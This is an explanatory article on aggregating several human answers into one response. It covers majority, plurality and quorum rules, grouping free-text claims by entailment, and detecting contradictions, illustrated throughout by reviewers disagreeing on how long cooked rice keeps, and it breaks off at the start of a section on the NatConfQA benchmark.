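# Combining several human answers into one response: majority voting, conflict detection and reporting no consensus

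## What it means to combine several human answers

Combining human answers means asking several people the same question and turning their replies into a single response, or reporting that the replies do not support one. The question may call for a category (is this email spam?), a number, or free text such as a translation or a piece of advice. Everyone who receives the question is a *respondent*, whether or not they reply, and usually some do not. The *aggregator* is whatever combines the replies. It can be a counting rule, a person, or an AI model that reads the replies and drafts a text.

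Developers of AI systems routinely use such procedures. They pay people to label the examples a model learns from, and the labellers often disagree. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) describes the common remedy of having several people label the same item and inferring the correct label from their answers. Developers also ask reviewers to correct what a model has written, and some assistants pass a user's question to a crowd and return one reply. When people choose from a few categories, several will usually pick the same one, so there is a most frequent answer. Free text allows practically unlimited answers, and Braylan and colleagues point out that every respondent may then give a different one. Someone must then decide which answers mean the same thing before votes can be counted.

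### The cooked-rice example

In a hypothetical case, an AI model tells a user that cooked rice keeps for four days in the fridge. To check this, the model's developer asks seven reviewers how long it keeps.

| Reviewer | Reply |
|---|---|
| A | "One day." |
| B | "Up to 24 hours, and reheat it only once." |
| C | "Three to four days." |
| D | "Four days at most; cool it within an hour." |
| E | "A day at most. Cool it quickly." |
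| F | "It depends how fast it was cooled." |
| G | (no reply) |

A *claim* is the smallest statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. B makes two claims, one about the time limit and one about reheating. A *vote* is one respondent's support for one claim or one option, counted once. B therefore has one vote on the time limit and one on reheating, and repeating a claim would not add another. A *contradiction* is a pair of claims that cannot both be true when read as answers to the same question. "One day" and "three to four days" contradict each other, but "Cool it quickly" contradicts neither.

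F replied and made a claim about cooling, but named no duration. On the question of duration, F's reply is therefore an *abstention*, a reply that takes no position. G's silence is different because nobody knows whether G had a view or even saw the question.

Official advice divides in much the same way as the reviewers. In Britain, the Food Standards Agency's *Home food fact checker*, last updated in July 2025, advises people to chill rice, ideally within one hour of cooking, eat it within 24 hours, and never reheat it more than once. In the United States, *Leftovers and Food Safety*, from the Department of Agriculture's (USDA) Food Safety and Inspection Service, allows longer, with two hours to refrigerate leftovers and three to four days to eat them. It does not mention rice, but Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, applies the same three to four days to cooked rice and other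 grains. In July 2026, Food Safety News' *Keeping America’s 250th Independence Day leftovers safe* (2026) repeated the USDA's warnings, still with a limit of four days.

American sources also disagree with each other. According to Chowhound's *How Long Is Rice Good For In The Fridge?*, the USDA's FoodKeeper app allows four to six days for rice. *Safety of Leftover Rice*, from the public advisory service N.C. Cooperative Extension, allows up to seven if the fridge stays at or below 41°F (5°C). It also explains why F had a point. Spores of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* can survive cooking, and if the rice then cools slowly or stands at room temperature, a toxin can form that reheating does not destroy. The service says rice should cool from 135°F to 70°F (57°C to 21°C) within two hours, and to fridge temperature within four more. Rice that misses the first target should be thrown out the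 same day, regardless of how long rice normally keeps.

So the model's "four days" is consistent with the usual American advice but not with the British advice. Reviewers in Leeds and Ohio could each have correctly given their local official figure, and the question did not mention where the user lives.

### From replies to a result

Three of the six replies (A, B and E) say "one day", which is half and so not a majority. If only the five replies that name a duration count, the same three votes are a majority of 60 percent.

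A *majority* here always means more than half of the votes in a stated denominator. A *plurality* means more votes than any other option has, even if that is less than half. A *supermajority* is a required share above one half, such as two thirds. On either count, "one day" has a plurality but falls short of two thirds.

*Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024) treats voting as a method of measurement. It lists four possible denominators: the nominal size of the group, its size without vacant places, the number of members present, and the number who did not abstain. An abstention lowers an option's share as much as a vote against it under the first three, but is left out of the calculation under the fourth. F's hedge therefore either deprives "one day" of its majority or has no effect, depending on the denominator, which the developer ought to choose before reading the replies.

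Combining answers can fail to produce a response in two ways. In a *negative result*, enough people replied but no option reached the threshold, so the replies show disagreement. In a *null result*, too few people replied to tell whether there is agreement. The *quorum* is the smallest number of replies needed for any verdict. If a developer wanted at least five replies and only A and C answered, the result would be null, even though A and C disagree.

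The work between question and result runs in roughly this order:

1. Break each reply into claims and match those that mean the same, so that "one day" and "up to 24 hours" become votes for one option.
2. Find the claims that contradict each other.
3. Count the votes against a stated denominator, giving some respondents more weight where there is good reason to.
4. Pick one of the replies as the response, or write a new text from several.
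5. Apply the quorum and the threshold, and return the response, a negative result or a null result.
6. If there is still no response, ask more people or go to *adjudication*, which settles a disagreement by discussion or by a further, usually more expert, judge.

### Agreement, consensus, truth and compromise

Two replies agree when they match, but we learn little from the match alone. A and B both allow one day, but A may be counting from the end of cooking and B from when the rice went into the fridge. Even if they mean the same thing, they may have different reasons, and Flater notes that a correctly recorded vote gives no information about why the person cast it.

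Consensus is agreement that passes some test within some group, and Flater collects several such tests. The International Organization for Standardization requires the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues, as judged by the committee's leadership. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, works by "rough consensus". Its guidelines rule out 51 percent as too little, but under a later advisory document, five people in favour and a hundred against might still qualify, because the soundness of the technical case matters more than the head count. Software cannot apply tests like these without a person to do the judging. For procedures that count votes, Flater proposes a minimum requirement that some option have a simple majority, without which there is no consensus under any reasonable definition. The example of five against a hundred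 is in tension with this requirement, but it is the right minimum for a system that has only votes. By this test, the rice reviewers have no consensus on duration if the denominator is all six replies.

Neither agreement nor consensus guarantees truth. Miller observes in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that researchers can reach a consensus because they share a bias or a common enemy, so the consensus by itself does not show that they know anything. Majorities can also be wrong about plain facts. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that most people answer incorrectly when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Asking more people would not correct this error and would only make the wrong majority more stable.

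*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) derives when a large share of the votes can be trusted. It considers answers from AI models, but the arithmetic also holds for people. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right and *b* the share held by the most popular wrong answer. Suppose the errors are spread out enough that *b* is at most (1 − *p*)/*L*, where *L* is roughly the number of wrong answers they are spread over. Since *p* cannot be negative, *b* cannot exceed 1/*L*, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If errors are spread over two wrong answers, a bare majority is enough. If *L* = 1, everyone who errs makes the same mistake, the threshold is 100 percent, and no level of agreement can show that an answer is right. The paper concludes that high agreement on a falsehood requires errors to concentrate on one specific wrong answer. These shares describe the whole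 population of possible answers, and the shares in a sample of seven reviewers can be very different.

The practical concern is therefore that people may share a source of error. Braylan and colleagues justify aggregation by saying they expect the errors of independent, unbiased people to tend to cancel out, but they warn that it may amplify a systematic bias that people share. If A, B and E all took their figure from the same web page, their three votes provide about as much evidence as one.

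A compromise is an answer that people accept, perhaps after discussion, although it may be nobody's first choice. If the reviewers discussed the question, they might settle unanimously on two days, which none of them proposed and neither the British nor the American agency recommends. Averaging can also produce an answer that nobody gave, without any discussion. It can work very well for estimates, because guesses that are too high and too low offset each other. In a 1987 study that Scientific American recounts, 56 students guessed the number of jelly beans in a jar, and their average of 871 was closer to the true 850 than all but one of the individual guesses. The rice reviewers, however, are split into two groups rather than scattered around one true number, and the average of their durations, a little over two days, falls between the two groups' answers.

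Discussion can also produce agreement on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) studied AI agents that debated questions with one another. The agents disagreed at the outset in 1,963 cases, and in 469 of those (23.9 percent) they had all converged on the same wrong answer by the third round. The rate may differ for people, but the finding is still a good reason to record each reviewer's answer before any discussion starts, because matching answers given afterwards may no longer be separate judgements.

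### One right answer, several compatible answers, or an opinion

Suppose three of five respondents give the same answer. What those three votes are worth depends on what kind of question they were answering.

If the question has one right answer, as the Philadelphia question does, a vote for one option is also a vote against the others. Agreement among three of five respondents is then evidence about which answer is right, though it is weak because the group is so small. Its strength also depends on how accurate and independent the respondents are.

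Many questions have several answers that are all correct together. Asked how to store leftover rice safely, one person may mention cooling it quickly and another reheating it only once. A vote count then shows only how many people thought to mention each point. Just one of the six reviewers, B, mentioned reheating, but no other reviewer disputed the advice, and the Food Standards Agency gives it too. Flater makes the general point that votes for one option do not show opposition to the rest. If the other reviewers were asked about B's claim directly, several might well agree with it.

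Combining compatible answers can produce a response that no single reviewer gave. "Eat it within a day, cool it quickly and reheat it only once" is sensible, and each part has support among the reviewers, but none of them gave all three parts. Flater describes the same problem in elections that fill several seats, where the most popular candidates can form a slate that appears on nobody's ballot. Support for the whole combination therefore has to be counted separately from support for its parts.

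On a matter of opinion, the count only describes the respondents. Suppose five people are asked whether it is worse to throw away good rice or to run a small risk of illness, and three would rather waste the rice. The other two have made no error, and a larger sample would only show more precisely how people divide. Returning the majority view alone discards most of what the answers showed. Braylan and colleagues advise that tasks suited to aggregation should be more objective than subjective, and give humour and political discourse as examples of subjective ones. The usual alternative to returning a single answer is a *soft label*, which keeps the distribution of answers, such as 60 percent one way and 40 percent the other.

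The question about rice only partly belongs with the one about Philadelphia. How fast bacteria multiply at a given temperature is a fact, but a recommended time limit also depends on judgements about how much risk to accept and how cold people's fridges really are. N.C. Cooperative Extension's seven-day limit applies only if the fridge is cold enough, which it says only a fridge thermometer can ensure. Two agencies could agree on all the microbiology and still publish different limits, and counting the answers for "one day" and "four days" would not show which limit the user ought to follow. If the developer had asked what the British agency advises, the only right answer would have been 24 hours, and C and D would have been wrong.

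## Turning written answers into countable votes

No two of the six rice replies use the same words, so a program that counted identical texts would find six options with one vote each. To get "three reviewers say one day", someone has to split the replies into claims, write equal quantities in the same form, group claims that mean the same thing, and record who supports each group. A person can do this for six short replies in a few minutes, but developers with thousands of questions leave it to software, usually a language model, and the software's mistakes can change which option wins.

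### Splitting and standardising

Two replies can agree in one part and differ in another. D and E give different time limits, but both want the rice cooled fast, and comparing their whole replies would miss that agreement. Lists cause the same problem. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pets that can test positive for the virus that causes COVID-19, where "dogs", "cats" and "ferrets" are all correct. The replies "dogs and cats" and "cats and ferrets" differ, but both support "cats". Nachshoni and colleagues therefore had a language model split each response into distinct answers before comparing them in pairs.

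Language models seem to be good at splitting text into separate claims. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used GPT-4 to list the factual claims in 21 short biographies. It produced 150 claims, and they agreed with every split. They had more trouble getting the model to work out which question each claim answered, and that step caused most of their procedure's errors. This matters for voting because only claims that answer the same question can be counted against each other. The developer asked the rice reviewers one question, but their replies answer at least three: how long rice keeps, how to cool it, and how often to reheat it.

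The next step is to write equal quantities and names the same way. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reproduces a grading prompt for science olympiad answers with explicit rules under which 6.69 equals 6.7, a compound may go by any of its names, and equal values in different units match. For the rice, each answer can be written as the longest storage time the reviewer would allow, in hours, so "one day", "up to 24 hours" and "a day at most" all become 24.

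C's "three to four days" and D's "four days at most" both become 96 hours, which discards C's hint that three days might be wiser. That is acceptable here because the developer wants to check an AI model's claim that rice keeps for four days, and both C and D would allow the fourth day. If the developer were choosing between three days and four, C's range would have to stay as written. Farquhar and colleagues met the same problem when their software treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as conflicting launch dates for a television service, although the exact day probably did not matter to the question.

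A developer can avoid much of this work by restricting the form of the replies. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers so that they could be compared exactly. In a free-text pilot, a similarity measure had ranked one model as the most unusual, but only because of its wordiness and formatting. With one-word answers, that model was in the more conventional half. But the restriction can also change what people or models answer. The models most often named Picasso when asked for a painter in one word, while their free replies favoured Vincent van Gogh. If the developer had accepted only a number of hours, F would have had to invent one or leave the question blank, and the point about cooling would have been lost.

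### Grouping claims that mean the same

Standard forms help little with ordinary prose. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same in context but share no word. A common solution uses *entailment*: one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two answers as the same if each entails the other. In outline, their procedure, which Farquhar and colleagues later refined, works like this:

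1. Attach the question to every answer. "Paris" on its own asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Take the next answer and ask a model whether it entails the first member of an existing group, contradicts it, or does neither. Then ask the same in the other direction.
4. If both directions give entailment, add the answer to that group. If no group matches, start a new one.
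5. Repeat until every answer has a group.

Farquhar and colleagues use the groups to calculate *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely a language model's repeated answers are spread over different meanings. In its simplest form it is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. Using natural logarithms, five rice durations have an entropy of 1.61 if each counts as a different answer, and 0.67 if they form one group of three and one of two. The same groups can also be used to count votes.

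Two-way entailment fails when one reply adds detail that the other lacks. E's whole reply entails "a day at most", but "a day at most" does not entail E's advice to cool the rice quickly. Splitting the replies first removes most such cases. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) instead accepts entailment in either direction, because one answer may only add information to the other. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used an intermediate rule that required one answer to entail the other and neither to contradict the other.

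Both looser rules are risky when answers state limits. Read literally, "rice keeps for one day" entails "rice keeps for four days at most", because one is less than four. The two statements also do not contradict each other. Software using either rule could therefore group A with D, although A would throw the rice away three days earlier than D. The standard form prevents this because it records the limits as 24 and 96 hours, which do not match.

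Another method is to prompt a general language model. The prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tells the model to judge meaning and ignore phrasing, length and expressions of confidence. "Everest" then matches "Mount Everest", and "I think it's Jupiter" matches "Jupiter". By the same rule, "probably a day" would count as a vote for one day. F's "it depends how fast it was cooled" needs different treatment because it states a condition and names no duration.

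### Why sameness does not chain

Comparing a new answer with only the first member of each group saves time, but it assumes that sameness is transitive: if X means the same as Y, and Y the same as Z, then X means the same as Z. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) lists transitivity among the requirements for sorting texts into separate groups. Transitivity holds for exact synonyms but fails when answers only have to be close enough to count as the same.

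Suppose three people answer 24, 36 and 48 hours, and the matching rule accepts differences of up to 12 hours. Then 24 matches 36, and 36 matches 48, but 24 does not match 48, so the result depends on the order in which the software reads the answers.

| Reading order | Groups | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 36, 48 | {24, 36} and {48} | Two to one for the group begun by "24 hours" |
| 36, 24, 48 | {36, 24, 48} | Unanimous |
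| 48, 36, 24 | {48, 36} and {24} | Two to one for the group begun by "48 hours" |

The same difficulty arises when a language model sorts all the answers at once. *D-Mem* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model compare three answers and report whether at least two share a meaning. The prompt covers cases where all three match, two match and one differs, or none match. The hours above fit none of these cases, because the middle answer matches both of the others but they don't match each other.

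*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* handles inconsistent matches with spectral clustering, which uses all the pairwise comparisons together to divide the answers where the links between them are weakest. A stricter and simpler rule is to admit an answer to a group only if it matches every member. For numbers, it is better still to convert them to a standard form and require equality, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A always equals C.

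### The table of claims by respondents

Once the claims are grouped, the rice replies fit into a table. "Vote" means the reviewer supports the claim, "other" means the reviewer gave a different answer to the same question, and "silent" means the reply does not address the claim.

| Claim | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one day | vote | vote | other | other | vote | abstains | no reply | 3 |
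| Keeps four days | other | other | vote | vote | other | abstains | no reply | 2 |
| Cool it quickly | silent | silent | silent | vote | vote | silent | no reply | 2 |
| Cool it within an hour | silent | silent | silent | vote | silent | silent | no reply | 1 |
| Reheat it only once | silent | vote | silent | silent | silent | silent | no reply | 1 |
| The limit depends on how fast it cooled | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent | vote | no reply | 1 |

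Silence on a claim is neither support nor opposition. For "Cool it quickly", it is more accurate to write that two of six reviewers gave this advice unprompted and none disputed it than to report a percentage. Reporting 100 percent support (two of the two who mentioned it) would make the group sound unanimous, while 33 percent (two of the six who replied) would suggest that four reviewers had doubts. D gets a vote for both cooling claims because cooling rice within an hour is a way of cooling it quickly. E gets a vote only for the general claim, since "quickly" might mean two hours.

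To keep to one vote per person per claim, the software should count the people in each group, not their statements. If B had written "up to 24 hours" and then "throw it away after a day", both statements would belong to the same group and count as one vote. Someone who wrote "a day, or maybe four" would have named two competing options without choosing, so it is safest to record an abstention on duration.

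F's answer counts as an abstention on how long rice keeps and as a vote for the claim that the limit depends on cooling. Nobody should guess which number F would give for rice that had cooled quickly, though the developer could go back and ask. The developer also needs to remove abstentions before grouping the answers. Otherwise three replies of "it depends" would form a group and could win a plurality. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem because GPT-4 often declined to answer. When more than half of its replies to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "unclear", they recorded the maximum possible uncertainty.

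Papers differ in how they count missing and unusable replies, so their percentages may not be comparable. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests language models on legal documents, an invalid response supplies no label but stays in the denominator, so F would stay in the denominator for duration. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts missing answers as abstentions, which would put G in the same category as F. The table records F and G separately, so the developer can apply either convention without rereading the replies.

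### How accurate automatic matching is

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment method by labelling 300 model-written answers by hand. The method was right 92.7 percent of the time on a set of trivia questions and 95.5 percent of the time on a set of questions about given passages. *SePer* (2025) likewise found that entailment agreed with human judgements of sameness more closely than word matching did, and nearly as closely as GPT-4 did.

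Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, are more critical of standard matching tools, which they tested on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. General sentence encoders, which turn a text into numbers that represent its meaning, gave an average similarity of 0.91 (where 1 is identical) to answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. Entailment models had the opposite fault, scoring short and long versions of the same correct answer at only 0.29. Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder to compare answers to a given question. This encoder improved existing methods for detecting a model's uncertainty in 120 of 126 test settings.

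Switching to entailment alone may not help. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching with a small entailment model on two question sets, and every method that relied on agreement became worse at spotting wrong answers, by 1.1 to 2.6 points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. An audit of 200 merged pairs found that 8 percent were clearly wrong. This fits the criticism by Hoche and colleagues, who found that off-the-shelf models of this kind did badly in their tests.

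Language models grade answers best when they have a trusted reference answer to compare with. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that several models, including the small Qwen3-4B, agreed with human graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other. In *SciEGQA* (2025), the majority verdict of several models matched human reviewers on 184 of 200 answers.

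A developer combining answers has no reference answer and must compare the answers with one another, which seems to be harder. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts grouped the answers in 100 lists of five and scored each list based on the grouping. Two Qwen2.5 models matched the experts' score exactly for 66 percent of the lists and came within one point for 91 percent. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 70 percent of 30 judgements about whether answers were consistent. That sample is too small for a precise rate, and it deliberately contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected cases.

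Newer models may well do better, but more informative measurements are needed to show it. *MInfoVisQA* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B as judges of the same answers to questions about images. Most answers did not match the reference exactly, so the choice of judge could affect the final scores. Without independent human judgements, the comparison could not establish which judge was most accurate. Reliability also depends on the language. *The Veln(ia)s is in the Details* (2025) found large models reliable at matching short answers in Latvian and Lithuanian, while a smaller one missed nuances, particularly in Lithuanian.

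Most of these tests used answers written by AI models. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models*, published in Information Systems Research, presents AQER, a framework that works with answers from people and does not sort them into groups. An encoder converts each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and AQER averages the vectors for each question. This average stands in for the unknown correct answer. Each worker's score is the average similarity between their answers and these stand-ins. AQER then recalculates the stand-ins with more weight on the higher-scoring workers, and repeats the process until the weights settle.

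The benefit of averaging grows with the number of answers. If the answers have an average similarity *S* to the truth and their errors are independent, the average of *M* answers has a similarity of about *S*/√(*S*² + (1 − *S*²)/*M*). With *S* = 0.5, averaging seven answers gives a similarity of 0.84, and averaging forty gives 0.96. If all the answers share the same error, the similarity stays at 0.5.

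The tests of AQER used two groups of 40 online workers, who each read two short Wikipedia texts and answered 15 questions from memory. A third set used students' answers to 87 computer science questions, divided among 20 simulated respondents. On the three sets, AQER's scores had correlations of 0.950, 0.915 and 0.964 with expert grades, compared with 0.888, 0.793 and 0.960 for a language model acting as judge. These results are strong for ranking people over many questions, but they don't measure how often AQER judges a single answer correctly. With only ten of the computer science questions, the correlation fell to 0.787. AQER can also fail when a large share of workers give the same wrong reply or write "I don't know", although the reweighting corrects milder cases. It would be a poor choice for the rice question alone, because the reviewers have no record on other questions and the average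 would blend two competing limits.

*Answer Quality Aware Aggregation for Extractive QA Crowdsourcing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows how often people's answers fail to match in NewsQA, a collection in which workers answered questions by marking words in a news article. At least two workers gave the same answer to 56.8 percent of the questions. For another 37.8 percent, a second group of workers had to choose among the answers. Workers never agreed on 5.3 percent.

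Zhu and colleagues then tried to settle the disputed questions automatically. Their best system ranked a correct answer first about 63 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a random ranking. Comparing the answers as isolated phrases also gave about 48 percent, but using the surrounding article raised this to between 58 and 59 percent. The part of the system that checked whether an answer was correct was 80.65 percent accurate where workers had agreed at once, but only 62.57 percent accurate where they had not. Software trained and tested on easy agreement may therefore do much worse on the questions where a developer most needs it.

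### How one bad match changes the result

A small error rate per pair adds up. Five answers form ten pairs, so a matcher that is right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right in only about 60 percent of cases. Many errors will not change the winner, but with so few votes some will. The following example shows how errors could affect the votes of the five reviewers who named a duration.

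| How the software matches | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | {A, B, E} and {C, D} | "One day" has a majority, 3 of 5 |
| Misses that 24 hours is one day | {A, E}, {B} and {C, D} | Two groups tie at 2 of 5 |
| Accepts one-way entailment, reads A first | {A, B, D, E} and {C} | "One day" appears to have 4 of 5 |
| Accepts one-way entailment, reads D first | {A, B, C, D, E} | "Four days at most" appears unanimous |

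The second row loses a real majority, and the third creates a false supermajority of more than two thirds. In the last row, the software reports unanimous support for the AI model's original advice, although most reviewers had corrected it.

Missed matches, which make agreement look weaker than it is, may be the more common fault. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* audited 57 decisions by Gemini 2.0 Flash and found eight wrong rejections and one wrong acceptance. In *Answer Consolidation* (2022), a trained model wrongly put 318 of 2,614 sentence pairs (12.2 percent) in different groups. In most of the errors examined in detail, the two sentences expressed the same meaning in different words, or matching them required knowledge about the thing named.

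False matches are more dangerous if the developer will act on the result, because they can hide a disagreement that someone ought to examine. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that false matches may be more likely between close meanings than distant ones, and respondents' disagreements are often between close meanings. *CLEV* (2025) traced many errors by language model judges to overlooked distinctions and to answers less specific than the reference required.

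A developer can test for both faults by reversing each doubtful match and counting again. If the majority disappears, a person should read the two answers and decide whether they match; otherwise, the match does not affect the result. With only seven reviewers, it is easier to have a person read all the groups from the start.

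## Finding answers that contradict each other

Grouping shows which reviewers gave the same answer, but not how the different answers relate. If software treats every difference as a conflict, it will report disagreements that don't exist. If it misses a real conflict, the response may present two conflicting time limits as if they agreed, or drop one without telling the user.

### Differences that are not contradictions

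In *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008), de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning prefer to count two sentences as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. A strict logical definition would require that they could not possibly both be true. Under the looser definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" contradict each other, although each could have sold the other a boat. It suits respondents' answers better because few people write precisely enough to exclude every odd reading.

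The two claims must also be about the same thing. One of the examples from de Marneffe and colleagues pairs a text that gives Pluto's moon a diameter of about 25 miles with another that gives the moon Titan 5,100 kilometres. Software that compares the numbers without noticing that there are two moons will report a contradiction. For a set of answers, the equivalent requirement is that both claims answer the same question in the same sense. Answers can differ without contradicting each other in at least four ways:

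| How the answers differ | General example | Rice example |
|---|---|---|
| They are complementary | Fever and a dry cough are both symptoms of COVID-19 | "Cool it quickly" and "reheat it only once" |
| One is more specific | The Titanic sailed in "April 1912" or on "10th April 1912" | "Cool it quickly" and "cool it within an hour" |
| They answer different readings of the question | The biggest airport by area is in Saudi Arabia, but the busiest is in Atlanta | One reviewer counts a day from cooking, another from when the rice went into the fridge |
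| They are true at different times or places | Same-sex marriage was legal in 32 countries by 2022, and in 38 later | Official advice is 24 hours in Britain and three to four days in the United States |

A useful test from *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of conflicting search results, is whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. The same person could recommend both quick cooling and a single reheating, but couldn't believe that the limit is both one day and four days unless the two limits apply in different circumstances.

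Answers from different times or places are the hardest to classify, because people often leave out the time or place. "32 countries by 2022" is still true, but without the date it is a false answer to a question about the present and contradicts "38 countries". The reviewers' time limits may contradict each other only because no reviewer named the country whose advice they were following.

Many real contradictions are simple mismatches between numbers, like the one about rice. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictory pairs from news reports, Wikipedia and other sources, and attributed 29 percent to numbers, 21 percent to incompatible wording and 18 percent to negation. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues collected contradictions for *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) and attributed 54.7 percent to numbers. In 42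 percent of these numerical contradictions, the numbers differed by only one, often in a date. Such mismatches are relatively easy to find, provided the software treats open-ended amounts as ranges, so that it doesn't flag "at least a day" as contradicting "four days".

### Testing claims in pairs

The usual tool is a classifier for *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding what one text implies about another. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and gives a probability for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Conflict detection uses the contradiction label instead of the entailment label used for grouping.

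As in grouping, the first step is to combine each answer with its question. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022), in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, trained a model to merge the two into one statement. In the rice example, the statement has to present the answer as an upper limit, because rice that keeps for four days also keeps for one. "The longest that cooked rice keeps in the fridge is one day" contradicts "The longest that cooked rice keeps in the fridge is four days".

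A low entailment score may only mean that the premise does not address the claim, so it is not a sign of contradiction. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati tested how much each label helps to pick the right answer in nine sets of multiple-choice questions. The answering model's own confidence gave an average accuracy of 84.08 percent. Adding entailment raised this to 84.31 percent, adding contradiction to 84.33 percent, and adding both to 84.57 percent. The contradiction label was about as informative as the entailment label, though neither added much. They also warn that three labels cannot express every relation needed to check an answer, such as "true in another country".

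The texts being compared should be short. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a summary containing a sentence that its source document did not support. When the classifier read the whole document and the whole summary at once, it gave a 0.91 probability that the document supported the summary. When it compared them one sentence at a time, no sentence in the document had more than a 0.04 probability of supporting the unsupported sentence. This is another reason to split respondents' answers into claims before comparing them.

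Comparing every pair of *n* claims takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five claims, 190 for twenty and 4,950 for a hundred. Grouping the claims first leaves far fewer. Once the software has sorted the five rice durations into two groups, it has only one pair left to test.

A *conflict graph* can show the results, with a point for each claim and a line between any two that contradict each other. Before grouping, A, B and E each have a line to C and to D, making six lines. After grouping, a single line joins "keeps one day" to "keeps four days", and the other four claims in the table have none. F's claim that the limit depends on cooling is compatible with both durations, but it suggests that either may need a condition.

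Drawing the graph before grouping also helps catch mistakes. If the software judges that A and B gave the same answer but only A conflicts with C, it has misjudged either the match or whether one of them conflicts with C.

False alarms add up over many pairs, just as matching errors do. If a classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of compatible pairs and its errors are independent, it has a 98 percent chance of reporting at least one conflict among the 190 pairs formed by twenty compatible answers. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives this as a reason not to declare a whole set inconsistent just because one pair was flagged.

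### Claims that conflict only in combination

Testing every pair can also miss a conflict. Song and colleagues give three statements about a train: it arrives at 8 or 9 AM, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two can be true together, but all three cannot.

Suppose three reviewers are discussing a tub of rice. One says that rice left out overnight must be thrown away at once, another says that this tub was left out overnight, and the third says that this tub will keep for four days. Each pair of answers is compatible, so the conflict graph has no lines, but at least one reviewer must be wrong.

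Comparing pairs may still give a hint. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) describes a test with three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT sometimes gave the first and last claims a lower consistency rating because it detected that one was a condition for the other. But a low rating for two compatible claims is a poor way to find the problem, since it does not identify the third claim involved.

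A model can also judge the whole set of answers at once instead of testing each pair. Song and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-4o, scoring each from 0 to 1 with equal weight on consistent and inconsistent sets. On sets of questions and answers, judging the whole set scored 0.926 and testing pairs scored 0.566. On sets of sentences, some of which conflicted only in combination, the scores were 0.710 and 0.493. Every inconsistent set of questions and answers contained a directly contradictory pair, so pairwise testing could have found them all, but it scored poorly because it tended to label consistent sets inconsistent. A much smaller model they trained for the task scored 0.969 on the sets of questions and answers and 0.941 on the sets of sentences.

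Models differ greatly in how often they detect such conflicts. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on 380 contradictory descriptions of where objects were on a fictional map. GPT-4o reported the contradiction in 15 percent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58 percent and o4-mini in 99 percent.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a way to find the claims responsible once a set is known to be inconsistent. The procedure looks for minimal conflicts, which are inconsistent groups of claims that become consistent if any one claim is removed. Checking each half of the set separately can miss a conflict that involves claims from both, so the procedure includes one half in each check while it narrows down the other. It then removes a small number of claims, including at least one from every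 conflict it has found, and checks the remaining claims again.

This procedure is designed to keep as many claims as possible, regardless of how many people support each one. In the rice example, removing "keeps one day" restores consistency just as well as removing "keeps four days". A developer who wants to favor claims with more support has to take the votes into account, but even claims that each have a majority can be inconsistent when taken together.

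### NatConfQA: can models report which answers conflict?

Nachshoni and colleagues built NatConfQA to test whether language models identify the particular answers that conflict, which is harder than noticing that a topic is controversial. Of its 677 questions, 269 have conflicting answers.

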